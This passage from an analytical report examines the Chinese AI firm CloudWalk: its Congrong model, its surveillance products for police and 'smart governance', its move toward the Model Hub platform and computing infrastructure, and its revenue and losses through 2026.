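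These banks can't have been Congrong customers at the time, because CloudWalk's industry models were still in pre-research that June. CloudWalk repeats the figure of more than 100 banks in its summaries for 2023, 2024 and 2025, so it is not evidence of growth since then either.

All three summaries list the same six finance products. Besides the identity checks, they include software that detects deepfakes and masks, a system that checks recordings of sales meetings for rule violations, and an automated marketing tool. CloudWalk does not mention Congrong when describing any of them. Its Congrong product for banks, according to Huanqiu, is a virtual customer manager that answers questions and asks its own follow-up questions. Huanqiu names no bank that uses it. The banks are still valuable to CloudWalk as potential buyers, because it already has software in their systems and knows the people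 who run them.

### Whether surveillance work continued

CloudWalk's annual report summaries for 2023 and 2024 list the same 25 software products, with almost identical descriptions, and many of them are for watching or identifying people. The summaries do not support the view that the company's enthusiasm for large models is a move away from surveillance.

CloudWalk sells a video-analysis system that it says will help the police "crack down" on crime with greater precision. Another system recognises faces from up to ten thousand cameras at once. A third checks drivers' faces at road checkpoints against up to 100 million records, to catch people driving without a valid licence. CloudWalk also sells a search tool for identifying unknown people, which can hold a billion portraits. No Chinese province has close to a billion residents, so a database of that size would have to cover most of the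 country or hold several pictures of each person. Even at a false-match rate of one in a million, each search of a billion portraits would return about a thousand false matches.

CloudWalk presents Congrong as the basis of its "smart governance" business, which covers schools, hospitals, housing estates, streets, hotels and tourist sites. CloudWalk says that cameras and sensors collect information about people, vehicles and objects, that CWOS analyses it, and that the company combines the results with expert knowledge to build a model that supports official decisions.

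Congrong has a smaller role in the detailed product descriptions. CloudWalk lists four smart governance packages. In three of them Congrong provides only the question-answering service, and the description of the fourth, for hospitals, does not mention it. The cameras, face-recognition terminals and watchlists are separate components. For example, the package for housing estates can track people's movements and includes nearly 100 models for managing a neighbourhood, alongside the assistant that tells residents about local shops. CloudWalk seems to have added Congrong to its surveillance packages without removing anything. The cameras may also use some of Congrong's vision models, but the lists do not show this.

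CloudWalk argues that a general model makes custom recognition cheaper, and its argument applies to police orders as much as to any others. The saving depends on the number of orders. Suppose a task costs *c* to develop the old way and *a* with the general model, which itself costs *F* to build. The general model saves money once the number of tasks exceeds *F* / (*c* − *a*).

CloudWalk has not published these costs. If, for example, the general model cut the cost of each task from 1 million yuan to 100,000, CloudWalk would need about 2,300 tasks just to recover the 2.09 billion yuan that it planned to spend on equipment. CSC Financial warned investors that the project might widen CloudWalk's losses in the short term and delay its first profit.

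According to CSC Financial, CloudWalk had been adapting smaller pre-trained models since 2019 for jobs such as reading financial documents and monitoring roads, and could do so within hours from a few examples. The company needed to manage with fewer engineers. Its research staff fell from 997 at the end of 2020 to 522 in June 2023, which CSC Financial attributed partly to faster project delivery and partly to business partners sending their own engineers to do custom work.

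Huanqiu suggests that CloudWalk might sell Congrong itself to the police, since one of its examples is an officer at the scene of an incident who looks up past cases and advice on what to do. It presents this as an expected benefit of large models and does not claim that any police force had the system.

The 2023 summary does not break down revenue by type of customer, so it can't show whether police work was growing or shrinking. An unchanged product list shows only what CloudWalk was willing to sell. But in its summary for 2025, published in April 2026, the company still named the police among its direct customers, along with governments, banks and airports.

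## From its own model to a platform for others' models, 2025 to 2026

In 2023 CloudWalk hoped to put Congrong into every industry it served. *2025年年度业绩预亏公告* (2026), its January 2026 warning to investors of another annual loss, described its strategy as "AI infrastructure + AI agents". Neither business requires CloudWalk to use its own model. The infrastructure consists of computing centres, platforms for training and running models, and supplies of training data. An agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out a task in several steps, such as checking a case file.

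Infrastructure accounted for much of the growth in 2025. CloudWalk wrote in the same notice that it had sped up construction of computing centres and training grounds, and that this work and AI applications had raised revenue significantly. Its interest in computing was fairly new, as it was still exploring an "eastern computing centre" with Huawei's cloud business in 2024, according to its annual report summary for that year.

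### Model Hub

CloudWalk opened Model Hub (云起Model Hub) on 13 July 2026. According to the Securities Times (证券时报) article *云从科技：上线“云起ModelHub”统一模型服务平台*, the platform gives companies and developers a single interface to many models, counts their calls and helps them manage the service. CloudWalk also wants its customers' agents to run on the platform.

A company that uses models from several developers normally needs an account with each developer and separate code for each interface. On a platform like Model Hub, the company's software sends every request to one address, in one format, and specifies which model to use. The platform passes the request on, returns the answer and records the amount of text in both, usually in tokens. The customer can send routine questions to a cheap model and difficult ones to an expensive model, or switch to a newer model by changing a name in its code.

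The platform keeps the difference between what customers pay for tokens and what it pays the model's developer or for the computing power to run the model. That margin is probably small, because other companies can resell the same models. CloudWalk's prices are not public, but if it kept half a yuan per million tokens, it would have to handle 100 trillion tokens a year, or about two trillion a week, to earn 50 million yuan. For comparison, the Chinese speech-technology company Unisound reported in *内幕消息2026年第三季度最新经营情况* (2026) that weekly use of its main general model had reached trillions of tokens.

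By 17 September Model Hub offered 72 models, according to Securities Times in *云从科技Model Hub接入GLM-5.3，模型矩阵增至72款*. The latest additions were GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.3-Flash, from the Chinese developer Zhipu. How fast the platform has grown is unclear without the number of models it opened with. The number of models is a poor measure of success, because adding one is fairly easy. CloudWalk supplied the information for both articles, and neither gives the number of customers or calls.

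It is also unclear whether Congrong is one of the 72 models. There is no confirmed list, and Securities Times names only the two GLM models. The newspaper lists "large models" and Model Hub as separate parts of CloudWalk's infrastructure, so CloudWalk may sell Congrong outside the platform. Even if Congrong is included, most of the 72 must come from other developers.

### Agents, computing, data and robots

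CloudWalk's other new businesses in 2026 are at an early stage, and Securities Times reported most of them in short items based on company information. In March, CloudWalk started an environment for running OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, at a national cybersecurity centre in Wuhan. The environment is meant to run agents under common security controls instead of having each user experiment alone. In August, CloudWalk became a service provider on Wuhan's public computing platform, where it is to offer local companies model training, content generation and agents.

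In September, CloudWalk signed a data-labelling agreement with a Wuhan college, 武汉华夏理工学院, according to Securities Times. The report does not give a price or make clear which side will do the labelling.

CloudWalk is also involved in training grounds where robots practise physical tasks and developers collect data to train the models that control them. It bought a stake in one in Guangdong in April and is taking part in two projects in Shanghai. In August it told investors that this business was still under development and that the effect of Shanghai's supportive policies on it was uncertain.

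### Whether CloudWalk is still developing Congrong

Congrong's last known test result is from 2024. CloudWalk reported that its multimodal model averaged 65.5 on OpenCompass, a Chinese evaluation platform, and ranked third in the world. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 69.9 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet 67.9. Congrong was nearly five points ahead of GLM-4V, an earlier model from Zhipu, whose newer models CloudWalk now resells.

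CloudWalk still listed a "Congrong multimodal large model" among its strengths in June 2026, in an announcement about a new AI centre in Guangzhou that it had co-founded. But there is no confirmed new version from 2025 or 2026, and the listing doesn't show that CloudWalk was still improving the model.

CloudWalk never raised the money it had hoped to get for large-model research by selling new shares. It had 1,036.9 million shares after the bonus issue of June 2023 and 1,040.0 million in mid-2026, according to its half-year summary, *2026年半年度报告摘要* (2026). Two awards under its staff share plans account for the whole increase of roughly three million shares.

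CloudWalk has also cut its research spending since 2023. Based on the percentages in its annual report summaries, it spent about 560 million yuan in 2022, 578 million in 2023 and 474 million in 2024. In the first nine months of 2026 it spent 70 million, down 59% from a year earlier, according to its third-quarter report, *2026年第三季度报告* (2026). The company attributed the fall to lower research pay, fewer outside purchases and less depreciation.

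On 30 September 2026, CloudWalk's fixed assets, including any servers it owns, had a total book value of 3.3 million yuan, down from 102 million at the end of 2024. Old machines can do more than their book value suggests, and CloudWalk could rent computing power or use a partner's. Still, it is very unlikely to be training a new general model that could compete with the leading ones. It could afford to keep adapting Congrong for particular customers, and the model's development now probably consists of this work.

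### DeepSeek and other open models

Chinese developers had meanwhile released good models for free. In its 2024 annual report summary, published in April 2025, CloudWalk wrote that DeepSeek-V3, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, matched closed models. It added that open models and small language models had greatly reduced the cost of using AI.

In April 2026 CloudWalk disclosed that it had stopped using some intangible assets it had bought, because DeepSeek's open release had made the technology less valuable and because integrating it was inefficient. CloudWalk did not name the assets, but since it had bought them, they were probably software or technology licences rather than Congrong itself.

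CloudWalk probably replaced some of its own technology with DeepSeek or similar models in 2025. A company has little reason to retire technology it has already paid for because of a free alternative unless it plans to use that alternative. However, there is no confirmed date for the change or list of affected products. CloudWalk continued this approach in 2026 with the OpenClaw environment and Model Hub, running and selling access to software others had written.

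### Revenue and losses

All the figures below come from CloudWalk's own reports, including *2025年年度报告* (2026) for the full year 2025 and *2025年第三季度报告* (2025) for the third quarter. Auditors checked the annual figures but not the half-year and quarterly ones. The net loss is the part attributable to CloudWalk's shareholders.

| Period | Revenue (million yuan) | Change on a year earlier | Net loss (million yuan) |
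|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 526.4 | −51% | 868.9 |
| 2023 | 628.1 | +19.3% | 643.5 |
| 2024 | 397.7 | −36.7% | 695.7 |
| 2025 | 500.6 | +25.9% | 555.6 |
| First half of 2025 | 169.0 | +40.2% | 229.8 |
| First half of 2026 | 100.3 | −40.7% | 78.8 |
| Third quarter of 2025 | 186.2 | +75.7% | 79.7 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 30.3 | −83.8% | 23.4 |

There is no confirmed figure for Congrong's revenue. CloudWalk divides its products into CWOS software and complete systems for particular industries, and Congrong can be part of either. The company's annual report summaries and its third-quarter report for 2026 do not list the model's revenue separately. We know only that Congrong brought in less than CloudWalk's total revenue, which was 130.5 million yuan in the first nine months of 2026.

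CloudWalk had lost money for seven and a half years in a row, according to 中国经济网 (China Economic Net) in *云从科技连亏7年半 2022年上市募17亿元中信建投保荐* (2026). By the end of September 2026 its accumulated deficit was 5.08 billion yuan, about three times the 1.7 billion it raised when it listed.

CloudWalk isn't about to run out of money. At that point it had 643 million yuan in cash and short-term investments, against 373 million in short-term loans, which had almost doubled since December. But its operations had used 119 million yuan in nine months, about 100 million of it in the third quarter. At the nine-month rate, the money left after repaying those loans would last less than two years.

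### Why revenue fell and the loss shrank

CloudWalk attributes the fall in revenue mostly to timing. It records revenue from computing-construction projects when customers accept the finished work, so one large project can greatly change a quarter's revenue. Customers accepted several such projects in 2025 and fewer in 2026.

This is true but explains only part of the decline. Revenue in the first half of 2026 was only 17% below the first half of 2024, before the surge, so the unusually good 2025 does explain most of the first-half drop. It does not explain why third-quarter revenue was 71% below the same quarter of 2024. In a note on research spending, CloudWalk adds that revenue had fallen because it had deliberately changed its mix of business.

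Some of the missing revenue may only be delayed. CloudWalk's inventory more than tripled between December and September, to 167 million yuan, and advance payments from customers rose by 31%. Both are consistent with unfinished projects that customers will accept later. The fourth quarter was also CloudWalk's strongest in 2024, but even if the company matched that quarter's revenue of 171 million yuan, its 2026 total would be about 302 million, the lowest since it listed.

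The lost construction work was not very profitable. CloudWalk kept 27% of its revenue after direct costs in the first nine months of 2025, and 43% a year later. Revenue fell by 225 million yuan between the two periods, but gross profit fell by only about 40 million.

CloudWalk's loss shrank over the same period mainly because it cut its other operating costs by 177 million yuan. It credits lower research, administrative and sales spending, and research accounts for over half of the saving. The rest of the improvement, about 70 million yuan before tax, came from items other than operating costs, probably mostly smaller write-downs. So the smaller loss is mainly a sign that CloudWalk is doing less, and isn't evidence of more demand for its products.

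Slow payment is the best-documented outside pressure on CloudWalk. The company wrote down 360 million yuan for 2025, equal to 65% of that year's net loss. Of this, 136 million was for bills and other debts that it did not expect to collect in full. The other 224 million covered inventory, work it could not yet bill for, idle equipment and the technology that DeepSeek had made less valuable. CloudWalk also blamed lower collections for the cash its operations used in 2026. Unpaid bills explain losses better than they explain falling sales, although a supplier that struggles to collect has good reason to turn down some orders.

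There is only limited evidence that cheap open models were a cause. CloudWalk does not give the size of the DeepSeek write-down, but its total intangible assets fell by only 57 million yuan in 2025, partly because of ordinary amortisation. Unless it bought a lot of new technology that year, the write-down was much smaller than the losses on unpaid bills. CloudWalk has not blamed open models for lost sales. It blamed a 32% fall in revenue in early 2025, shortly after DeepSeek became famous, on fierce competition and fewer new orders, but did not name the competitors. Other Chinese companies have continued to grow while selling their own models. Unisound's revenue rose by 53% in the third quarter of 2026, when CloudWalk's fell by 84%.

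Weak government demand is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because CloudWalk's published results do not separate government customers from others. The best comparison is with Intellifusion (云天励飞), a Shenzhen company that also sells computer vision. *关于2025年年度报告的信息披露监管问询函的回复公告* (2026), Intellifusion's reply to questions from the Shanghai Stock Exchange, reports that the company's 2025 revenue from system integrators, public bodies and business parks fell 31%, while revenue from corporate customers, almost all of it from computing services, more than doubled. CloudWalk turned towards computing in the same year, so the two companies may well have been responding to the same market.

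Sanctions are the weakest explanation for the recent decline. They may have made Congrong more expensive to develop, but CloudWalk does not mention them when explaining its 2025 and 2026 results, and its customers are mostly Chinese. Intellifusion's total revenue rose by 46% in 2025, although the United States had put it on the Entity List on the same day as CloudWalk. SenseTime, which is under similar restrictions, increased its revenue by 33% that year to more than five billion yuan, ten times CloudWalk's.
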